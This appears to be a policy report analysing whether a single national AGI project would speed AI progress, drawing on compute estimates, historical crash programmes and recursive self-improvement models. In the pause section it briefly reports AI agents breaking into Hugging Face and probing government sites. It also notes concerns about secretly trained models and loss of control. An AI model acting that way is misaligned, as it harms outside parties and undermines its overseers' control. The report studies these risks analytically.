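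The estimates are this loose partly because companies rarely publish how much compute a model took. The 2024 estimate is also based on the false assumption that all developers at a given date have equally good methods. Epoch AI mentions a critique that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Most of the estimates also leave out much of what happens after the main training run, when developers teach a model to reason through problems step by step. The 3× and 6× rows are reasonable to work with, but the evidence doesn't rule out the others.

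### Whether better methods need more compute

All the rows assume that methods improve at the same pace however much compute researchers have. If more compute also brings better methods, pooling is worth more than the table shows.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that the 2024 paper estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements, which they took from the literature, contributed another factor of less than 10, so they could account for a total gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

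Much of the rest appeared when they compared designs at larger sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a weak level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a stronger one. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, and estimated a 352-fold advantage for the transformer and a 3,360-fold total gain since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that total comes from the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be only 20-fold.

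Efficiency measured against an LSTM therefore rises every year even if nobody invents anything, because training runs keep getting larger. A project would get that part of the progress along with the extra chips. If all the apparent progress came from larger runs, the methods term would drop out of the formula and pooling would again save 13 months (own arithmetic).

That is an extreme case, and the evidence for it is thin. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stayed below 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusion depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out reasoning models and everything else developed since 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues considered the same effect in 2024 but left it out of their main model because it appeared negligible in their data.

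A project that jumps far ahead in compute may also gain less from it if nobody has yet found methods suited to that scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) illustrate this scale dependence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with a deliberately simple model, in which capability equals compute multiplied by either compute or the quality of methods, whichever is smaller. While methods are ahead of compute, a 4.5-fold increase in compute raises capability about 20-fold. Once compute has overtaken methods, the same increase raises it only 4.5-fold. They add that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to grow. If so, researchers have had little reason yet to look for methods suited to a run 16 times larger than the next one planned.

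Researchers also need compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a standard economic model of research, in which the quality of methods, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much additional experimental compute helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, each doubling of experimental compute comes with λ/β doublings in the quality of methods. The paper cites an estimate of about 0.95 for that ratio at OpenAI.

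In this model, a one-time jump in compute brings a matching jump in methods after a delay, so pooling is again worth the full 13 months. The model leaves out researchers, but Whitfill and colleagues add them in an appendix, using an estimate that labour accounts for about two thirds of the research input. With that share, and methods improving 3× a year, pooling is worth between nine and ten months (own arithmetic).

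A fair estimate is therefore that pooling would bring AGI forward by 7 to 13 months if methods improve threefold a year, and that the 16-fold jump would bring it forward by 13 to 24 months. The project could reach the upper ends of these ranges only if it gave experiments their usual share of the chips instead of using all of them for one giant training run.

### From compute to longer tasks

Effective compute is an abstraction, so it helps to check the result against how models perform on tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months.

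Whitfill and colleagues argue that growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so halving the second would halve the first. Any two quantities that rise exponentially will appear related, so they tested the claim within two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, methods stay nearly constant while compute varies. Across 30 data points and a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in horizons within the groups they compared, or 95 percent after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

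At that slope, pooling's 4.5-fold increase doubles the horizon, and the 16-fold increase multiplies it by 3.5. With a doubling time of seven months, those gains equal 7 and 13 months of progress (own arithmetic). The same data imply that methods improved by about 3.5× a year, close to the 3× in the worked example, so the match with the formula is weaker evidence than it seems.

Horizons have grown faster since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put it at a little over four months. At those rates, one doubling of the horizon from pooled training compute equals three or four months of progress, and the 16-fold jump equals five to eight months. These figures exclude any benefit from extra experiments.

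The evidence is also weaker than the fit suggests. It covers only two model families, most of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the curve flattens somewhat among the largest models. The model also assumes that AI systems will not take over the research. METR researchers Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) take a middle view in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They expect that limits on compute would slow the horizon's growth somewhat and that more work on algorithms would partly compensate.

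A different dataset makes compute look more important. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It attributes 80 to 90 percent of the best models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to the amount of training compute. Over that period, methods that spread across the industry made compute 7.5 times as productive, while the compute used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold.

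The 5,000-fold increase looks too high. Of the two top models compared, the earlier, Llama 2 70B, took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP by the paper's formula, so the increase would put the later one, GPT-4.5, at about 4 × 10^27. That is ten times Epoch's figure for Grok 3, which Berg and Ho regarded as the largest training run up to mid-2025 (own arithmetic). An overestimate would inflate the share of progress attributed to compute, and could also explain why GPT-4.5 appears unusually inefficient.

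They also found that, after allowing for compute, developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as models at the 10th. This result matters more for a project. Some of the spread is noise or specialisation, but it is much wider than the 4.5-fold gain from pooling chips, so one badly designed run could wipe out that gain.

### What extra chips do not hurry

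Small trial runs often fail to predict the results of large ones. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who worked on the main training of GPT-4.5, said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Good ideas can also look unimpressive at small scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in small models, and Gundlach and colleagues think other good ideas could be equally hard to recognise before someone tries them on a large run.

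So a developer has to scale up in steps, waiting for the results of each before starting the next. A project that skips two years of compute growth also skips the training runs that companies would have learned from during those years. If it needs one additional large trial, 100 days of training and a month of analysis would take up more than four months, or about a third of the 13 months gained from the 16-fold jump (own arithmetic).

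GPT-4.5, whose training took longer than expected, also shows that a large training run may bring little if the important advance is happening elsewhere. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, it scored 2.09, below the 2.16 of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length. GPT-5 followed less than six months after GPT-4.5 and scored 2.65. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 a year, so the gap between the two was about a year of normal progress. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 matched Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, with about a fifth of the training compute. One pair of models can't establish a rate of progress, but Epoch also observed in February 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A project that had spent 2025 building the largest possible run of GPT-4.5's kind would have been scaling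 up the wrong training method.

Better data probably explains part of that rise. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and public collection of text. Between 2019 and 2025, better text made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. Most of these collections are better selections from the same copy of the web, which limits how much further developers can improve them. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP and think careful selection may matter less for large models.

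Developers now also pay for training environments, which are simulated tasks with a way to check the result. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build them for skills such as using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data and environments. A government could spend more, which would probably help because different firms can build different environments at once. But someone still has to work out what counts as good work in each occupation, and some results take months to appear. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow very rapid progress but not stop it.

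### Whether AGI is an engineering problem

All these estimates assume that more effective compute eventually leads to AGI. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask how anyone could tell whether this is true. They point out that the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend it on. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into parts, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, that different teams could work on at the same time.

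Levin and Maas call this later stage the runway. They think AGI probably has one, but that it might instead depend on a single late discovery that more money couldn't speed up. A government can also wrongly believe it has reached the runway. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, pursuing something like AGI long before anyone knew how to build it.

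They suggest six signs that the runway has arrived, and the evidence on them in late 2026 is mixed. Progress clearly depends on capital, developers can try several approaches in parallel, and researchers can estimate how performance grows with compute, at least on tests. Feedback is fast in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but slow in most other work. The evidence is weakest for the first sign, a set of defined sub-problems that would add up to AGI once solved. Developers buy training environments one skill at a time, which Patel takes as a reason to doubt that they are close to a system that learns as people do.

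The last sign is how well-informed organisations behave. In 2020 Levin and Maas judged that the runway was probably still some way off, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. By that test, the industry now believes it is on the runway. But Levin and Maas defined a Manhattan-scale effort as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, beyond the means of private companies. That multiple is no longer available, because all the AI chips in the world came to only about nine times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. If AGI is an engineering problem, companies are already moving towards it as fast as they can, and a government could speed them up only modestly.

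Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the industry is taking the wrong approach. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system trained mainly to predict text doesn't learn how the physical world works and can't plan reliably in it.

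Recent results make the stronger versions of this view hard to defend. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player must discover. People can solve all of them, but the best model scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under standard conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

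Systems built on language models have got much better at working out unfamiliar rules, which sceptics expected to be very hard for them. But both tests have answers that a computer can check, and the ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming GPT-6 Astra is AGI. LeCun could still be right about work in the physical world, or about long projects with no clear score. If he is, a national project would produce a stronger language model some months early, but it would bring AGI closer only if its researchers used some of the chips to look for a different method.

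## What merging the companies would gain and lose

The estimates so far count only the chips that a merger would transfer. A merger would also put several thousand researchers from rival companies into one organisation, which could speed up their discoveries or slow them down. Either effect would matter because, if compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, better methods account for a little under half of the growth in effective compute.

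### What a merger adds besides chips

Competing companies each train models of roughly equal ability, and a single project would need to train only one. The 3.5-fold gain from pooling already includes the chips this would free, so they add nothing to the estimate.

Merging would also let the companies share their best training techniques, which each now keeps secret. The gain depends on how much the best company would learn from the rest, which nobody outside the companies can measure. If its rivals' methods doubled its efficiency, a given capability would arrive about three months earlier, or about five months earlier if they tripled it (own arithmetic, assuming effective compute grows 12-fold a year).

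Tripling is probably too optimistic. The economist Sebastien Laye points out in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that nearly all the leading research teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs, and California, where most of them work, doesn't enforce non-compete agreements.

Some evidence from genetics suggests that restricting access to knowledge slows other people's work. Heidi Williams, in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), studied genes that the company Celera had sequenced first and sold access to. She found 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development on those genes than on comparable ones in the public domain. A merger would remove this kind of barrier between the companies' own staff, but not for outsiders.

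### Why four times the researchers do not work four times as fast

Researchers in a larger group more often have the same ideas, and adding people doesn't shorten some steps, such as a 100-day training run. Coordination also gets harder, since the number of possible pairs rises from 45 among ten people to 780 among forty. Fred Brooks, who managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

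Suppose, for illustration, that a team's research pace rises with the square root of its size. A company with 1,000 researchers merges with three others of the same size:

| Researchers | Pace, relative to one company | Added by the last 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| 3,000 | 1.73 | 0.32 |
| 4,000 | 2.00 | 0.27 |

If speed grows with the square root of staff size, four times the staff would work twice as fast. That exponent of 0.5 is an assumption. With 0.8 they would work about three times as fast, and with 0.3 about one and a half times.

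Even a doubling overstates the benefit, because the four companies already learn from one another through papers, products and hiring. If every discovery spread to all of them immediately, merging would not speed up progress at all. If the true gain is 25 percent, methods that had improved threefold a year would improve about fourfold. The project would then make three years of ordinary progress in 2.7 years, saving between three and four months (own arithmetic).

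### What the project would lose

The merged project would lose people by requiring security clearances. Non-citizens normally can't hold one, and US citizens have often waited more than half a year for a Top Secret clearance. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker* found that 38 percent of top-tier AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. The tracker doesn't record citizenship, so it doesn't show how many would be ineligible. If a third of the merged staff in the example above left or failed to qualify, the remaining 2,667 would work 1.6 times as fast as one company instead of twice as fast. The loss would be worse if it included many of the few hundred people who design the largest training runs.

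The government can make exceptions to its security rules. Enrico Fermi was legally an enemy alien when the United States entered World War II, and a year later he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor. In 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, overrode his own security officers to clear Robert Oppenheimer. An AI project could make similar exceptions for researchers born in China, but its officials would have to accept the blame if one of those researchers turned out to be a spy.

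Secrecy inside a project also has drawbacks. Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were handling enriched uranium dangerously because nobody had told them enough about the bomb to recognise the risk. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the danger. AI companies already hide their results from each other, so people inside a merged project might well talk more freely with each other than they do now. But they would talk less with universities, chip designers and developers of open models, who all contribute methods the companies use.

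The loss of rival approaches is harder to quantify. A small reasoning model outscored GPT-4.5, which was very expensive to train. If each of five companies independently had a 30 percent chance of picking the next method that matters, the chance that at least one would pick it is 83 percent (own arithmetic), compared with 30 percent for a project that backs one method. Real companies copy one another, so their chance is lower than 83 percent. A project could also pay for five teams of its own, as the Special Competitive Studies Project's moonshots would. But each team would need the project managers' approval to keep its chips, while a rival company needs only an investor.

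Investors might leave as well. They pay for chips because they expect companies to sell what the chips produce, and a classified project would have much less to sell. If the four largest builders cut their planned $725 billion for 2026 by a third, an Apollo-scale federal budget of $244 billion would only replace what they had withdrawn (own arithmetic). *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, a September 2026 column in Hindustan Times, predicts that investors will stop funding American research if companies can't sell the results or if free Chinese models undercut their prices, and that the national security state would then probably absorb the leading laboratories. In that case, the loss of private money would have led to the national project rather than resulted from it, and the project would look much better by comparison.

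### Forethought's assessment

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most systematic comparison of one project with several. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the piece as a rough research note.

The note lists pooled compute as a reason a merger could speed up AGI, and more bureaucracy, less innovation and possible Chinese interference as reasons it could slow it down, but leaves open which effect is larger. As a rough test, if pooling brings AGI forward by 7 to 13 months, the range given in the previous section, delays totalling a year would cancel most or all of the gain. A year is a plausible guess for how long it would take to negotiate with five companies, get security clearances for their staff and make their software work together, although much depends on whether the companies can keep training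 models in the meantime.

Forethought is also unsure whether merging would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. It would also be a more attractive target, and if it were large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought thinks the government could protect several companies about as well if it chose to. The strongest security argument for merging is therefore that officials could do this for one organisation but not for five, and Forethought says it isn't expert on that point.

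Forethought's best guess is that merging the companies would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it is "very uncertain". A single project would have no rival with the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. It would feel little pressure to sell its best systems to the public, and it would be closer to the president than any company is now. Someone might secretly train its models to serve one person or faction, and fewer outsiders would be able to find out. Forethought also thinks that whether a project is run well or badly matters more than how many projects there are.

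The note also disputes the common claim that a merger is coming anyway. Rising training costs favour fewer companies, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Antitrust law also makes a merger less likely, and a government that wants more control can use defence contracts instead.

Forethought suggests one design that would avoid some of the losses. The project would do only the main training and the safety tests, then share models close to its best with private companies, which would refine them for particular uses and sell them. Investors could still fund these companies, and the companies would still compete. But much of the recent progress has come from the later stages of training, so a project limited to the first stage would either fall behind in the later ones or depend on the companies it supplies.

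In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought later examined a project shared between several governments. One note in the series tentatively judges such a project both feasible and desirable. Forethought thus objects less to merging itself than to one government, and perhaps one leader, controlling the result.

### Thierer's case against government control

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes all forms of government ownership. He wrote it in June, after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies and officials reportedly discussed taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

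His main argument is that competition is a way of finding out what works. Nobody knows in advance which company or technique will succeed, so officials who choose between them will often choose wrongly, and firms will put their effort into pleasing officials. Several of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. If a government had merged the best laboratories in 2020, before Anthropic or xAI existed, Anthropic's founders might never have been able to leave OpenAI and start a competitor.

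Thierer argues that control leads to stagnation, citing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air fares and routes for four decades. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to run it, concluded that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that the only remedy was to abolish it. Thierer also cites the Trump administration's recent use of its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Members of Congress would have similar reasons to keep a project's laboratory or data centre open in their own states.

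He adds that a government with influence over AI companies would also influence what their models tell people. That is a serious objection to a permanent arrangement, but it has little bearing on how soon AGI would arrive.

The airline case is weak evidence about a crash programme. Regulators protected incumbents over decades, with no deadline and no single technical goal. A three-year project might finish before most of that damage set in. The Atomic Energy Commission is a closer precedent, offered by an opinion piece in The Hill that OODA Loop summarises. The Commission took over the wartime bomb plants in 1946 and, according to the piece, put weapons ahead of civilian electricity that could have cost consumers almost nothing. That cost claim isn't credible, because most of the cost of nuclear power is in building the plant. But the Commission illustrates that an emergency body can outlast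 its emergency and keep its original priorities.

Supporters of a project mostly reply that the government needn't direct the research. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the Army's wartime role as creating and securing a space where scientists could build the bomb. Aschenbrenner likewise wanted the state to provide security and authority, not research. Laye wants the government to set benchmarks, coordinate compute, protect the laboratories and fund a few long shots. None of this would require merging the companies.

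This reply works well for the milder forms of project. It is weaker for a single project, because somebody has to decide which team gets the chips, and even scientists would have no market or rival to show them when they were wrong. Laye himself reports that a workshop of six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts was sceptical of large-scale direct government management. Those experts did see a clear role for the government in protecting private laboratories from espionage.

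### How much speed past programmes bought

Several earlier programmes provide some evidence on the effects of bureaucracy and competition. The last column of the table gives rough estimates made for this comparison, since we cannot observe what would have happened otherwise.

| Programme | Goal | Cost | Duration | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | An atomic bomb | $2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars | 1942–1945 | Three years or more |
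| Apollo | People on the Moon before 1970 | About $98 billion in 2008 dollars | 1961–1969, to the first landing | Probably a decade or more |
| Human Genome Project | The full human DNA sequence | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | 1990–2003 | About two years, after a rival appeared |
| Operation Warp Speed | 300 million Covid vaccine doses by January 2021 | Up to about $18 billion | May to December 2020, to the first authorisations | Weeks for the first vaccine, months for supply |
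| Fifth Generation | Japanese computers that could reason | About ¥54 billion ($400 million) | 1982–1992 | None |

The Manhattan Project went from its formal start to a bomb in three years, and spent its two billion dollars without congressional oversight (Mahncke 2003, *Racing for the Bomb*). According to the Department of Energy (2010), it was the only wartime bomb effort to succeed, partly because Britain could not spare the resources for a full programme while fighting for survival. The best comparison for speed is Britain's later programme. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, nearly six years later, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. An American programme at a peacetime pace, without that head start, would probably have taken longer.

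Money saved time mainly because it let Groves pursue several routes to the bomb at once. His contractors built plants to enrich uranium in different ways, and others to make plutonium, before anyone knew which would work. When the simpler design for a plutonium bomb failed in 1944, Los Alamos could turn to a harder one that a small group was already studying. Ord (2022) grades the steps to the bomb by difficulty, giving the top grade to those that took either many years of worldwide science or the largest industrial project ever undertaken. Money could buy the industrial project but not the science, as Levin and Maas also argued.

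Apollo brought the Moon landing forward by even more years, because nobody else would have paid for one. NASA's 1959 plan was to land people on the Moon some time after 1970. The first landing came eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, and no other country had landed people there by late 2026.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares the two programmes with energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s, which most observers consider less successful. Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests* puts annual spending, in 2008 dollars, at $4.4 billion for the bomb, $7 billion for Apollo and a little under $3.4 billion for energy. Energy received less money, but the gap was not enormous. Researchers quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the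 Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* also note that the bomb and the Moon landing each had a single government customer, while new energy technology succeeds only if many people and firms adopt it.

A rival can speed up a public programme, as the Human Genome Project shows. The project began in 1990 with a 15-year schedule, and by early 1998 its laboratories had finished only a few percent of the sequence. In May of that year the biologist Craig Venter announced that the company soon known as Celera would sequence the whole genome in three years for a tenth of the money. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funded part of the public work, sharply increased its funding. By autumn the project had moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and added an earlier target for a rough draft. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

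Much faster sequencing machines reached both sides at about the same time, so Celera wasn't the only reason the public Human Genome Project sped up. Celera also used the public project's data, so it wasn't fully independent. But the public project already had the same goal, money and scientists before May 1998, and it changed its schedule only after a competitor appeared. If the government had merged the two at the start, they would have duplicated less sequencing but probably finished later.

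Operation Warp Speed, the programme that AI proposals cite most often, including those from Laye and the Special Competitive Studies Project, didn't merge any companies. Officials backed six vaccines based on three technologies, and paid companies to manufacture doses before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked. Pfizer took a large advance order but no American development money, and got its authorisation on 11 December 2020, a week before Moderna, whose development the government had funded. The programme therefore did little to speed up the first vaccine. It did more to increase supply, although it missed its target by a wide margin. The companies had released about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, according to the Government Accountability Office.

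No company has a finished design for AGI, whereas Warp Speed was possible mainly because a vaccine design existed early. Moderna designed its vaccine within days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, so almost all the remaining work was testing and manufacturing, which can be done at the same time with enough money. Laye wrote in July 2025 that he was "certain" a similar programme could produce, within a year, AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, but he gave no calculation to support that timeline.

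Japan's Fifth Generation project came closest to merging rival firms to build AI. The trade ministry, MITI, had the big electronics companies lend engineers to a new institute in Tokyo, which set out to build computers that reasoned by formal logic on many processors at once. The engineers built working prototypes, but ordinary processors improved so quickly that the special machines had little advantage, and customers didn't want logic programs. In 1992 MITI gave the software away. The project's leaders had chosen their approach at the beginning, and the companies in it had little reason to prove them wrong.

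Yet MITI had succeeded with much the same method a few years earlier. From 1976 to 1980 it brought five firms together to improve how memory chips were made, and Japanese companies went on to lead that market. The firms knew what to build because IBM and others had shown the way. Joint laboratories seem to work well when the target is known, but badly when they have to choose among unknown ones.

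### What AI has in common with the bomb

A national AI project would resemble the Manhattan Project in some ways. It would need huge industrial plants and a small number of specialists, and its supporters fear that a hostile country will finish first. The same fear started the Manhattan Project, which Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* traces to the late 1930s, when scientists such as the Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard worried about a German bomb.

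The US government's position in AI is almost the reverse of its position in the Manhattan Project. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* says the most important difference is that the government started the bomb project, ran it and understood the science. A South China Morning Post commentary adds that the government seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents, even where firms such as DuPont did the work. Today the companies own or rent the chips, employ the specialists and know the methods, and the commentary describes Washington as a tenant. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that the heads of these companies also decide which models the public gets.

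When the Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942, it had almost no existing effort to disrupt. Physicists were working on small university contracts, and no company stood to profit from a chain reaction. A government that takes over AI in 2027 would interrupt the best-funded private research effort in history and then have to restart it. Earlier national programmes also seem to have saved more time when others were doing less of the work already. Apollo saved the most, since nobody else would have done the work, while the vaccine and genome programmes saved much less because capable companies were already involved. AI is closer to the vaccine case on this measure, because capable companies are already developing it.

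The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the bomb came more from talent and steady research funding than from a sudden sprint. If that is right, work visas and long-term grants would help the United States more than a merger would, though the visas and grants would not show results by 2028.

### A single project would be easier to stop

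A government that controls the only frontier project could also use its authority to slow AI down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for countries to build the means to halt AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think advanced AI is likely to kill everyone if companies continue on their present course. They consider a US national project too dangerous to recommend, but acknowledge that a later slowdown might be simpler with fewer developers to coordinate. The project could even switch to building the technology for enforcing an international halt.

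MIRI expects that a national project would reduce the risk of misuse from high, under today's light regulation, to low, because fewer people could obtain dangerous models. It expects the risks of war and of permanent authoritarian rule to rise from medium to high. It rates the risk of losing control of the AI itself as high in both cases, since a project in a race would have little time for caution. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they give even sympathetic readers of MIRI's argument reason not to count on a merger alone to make AI safer.

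Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether to merge and asks how a single project could stop itself. One organisation could set one group of danger thresholds without worrying that a less careful rival would gain by ignoring them. She proposes that:

- any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague, then justify it in writing within the hour, with more senior approval needed for longer pauses;
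- the president could also order an immediate halt;
- a board of technical experts would have to approve each major step by a supermajority, such as starting a training run or using the new model for research inside the project.

Before each step, the technical teams would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing one for very advanced models and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

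Such rules would use up part of the time that pooling saves. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute. A 16-fold jump is four doublings, so if the project stopped for a month of tests at each, it would lose four of the 13 months it had gained (own arithmetic). A project that skipped the intermediate tests would keep those months, but it would first discover any dangerous new ability in its largest model.

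Companies can also pause without a merger, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, the company stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In late September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that OpenAI had paused training again and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

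So companies can pause even while competing. But each company decided for itself, and nobody could make the others wait. 9to5Google reported that Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, within a week of OpenAI's September announcement. In a single project, one order would stop all frontier training in the country.

It is unclear whether anyone would give that order. Congress would have funded the project to reach AGI first, and Forethought expects that this would make slowing down at the crucial moment politically harder, even with a larger lead. The Manhattan Project supports that worry. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* recounts that the bomb began as a deterrent against Germany, but as work and spending continued, people came to assume it would be used. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere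 near a bomb. Work continued at full speed, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because of that news. The people in charge never took seriously the proposals of a group of Chicago scientists who tried to reopen the question of how to use the bomb.

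## Whether AI research done by AI would enlarge a head start

As long as people do most of the research, pooling chips saves a project months rather than years. Supporters of a project hope to gain more time because AI systems are starting to do AI research. Dario Amodei argued in 2025 that since AI can help to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This process, usually called recursive self-improvement, is a matter of degree. A weak form has already begun, since developers use today's models to write much of the code behind the next ones.

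### How the loop works

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts from an AI that can do everything a company's researchers do. Suppose copies of this AI find a way to run a model on half the computing power. The company can then run twice as many copies on the same chips, and the larger group looks for the next improvement. This loop needs no new hardware, so it could run much faster than loops that depend on better chip designs or more chip factories. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) treats those loops separately.

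Improvements get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones, which works against the loop. Progress speeds up only if r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, is greater than 1. The table shows how long each successive doubling of efficiency would take if the first took six months. The figures are this report's own calculations and assume that the number of chips stays fixed, AI does all the research, and no AI copies duplicate each other's work.

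| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson think the efficiency of language models has doubled about every six months, which is probably faster than research effort has grown, so they expect r to be above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that the loop would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

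The estimate of r depends heavily on what one counts as research effort. Eth and Davidson count only human researchers, while Cunningham and colleagues also count the chips used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental chips both grew about threefold a year, as fast as methods improved, and so get an r of exactly 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find the evidence for values above 1 suggestive, but think the data are too weak to settle the question without deliberate experiments.

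### Whether a shortage of experiments would stop it

The main objection is that researchers have to test ideas by training models, and a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips can't run a thousand times as many tests. Whether this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, more thought can make up for fewer experiments, such as by choosing better ones to run. If it is well below 1, extra researchers add little once the available chips are fully used.

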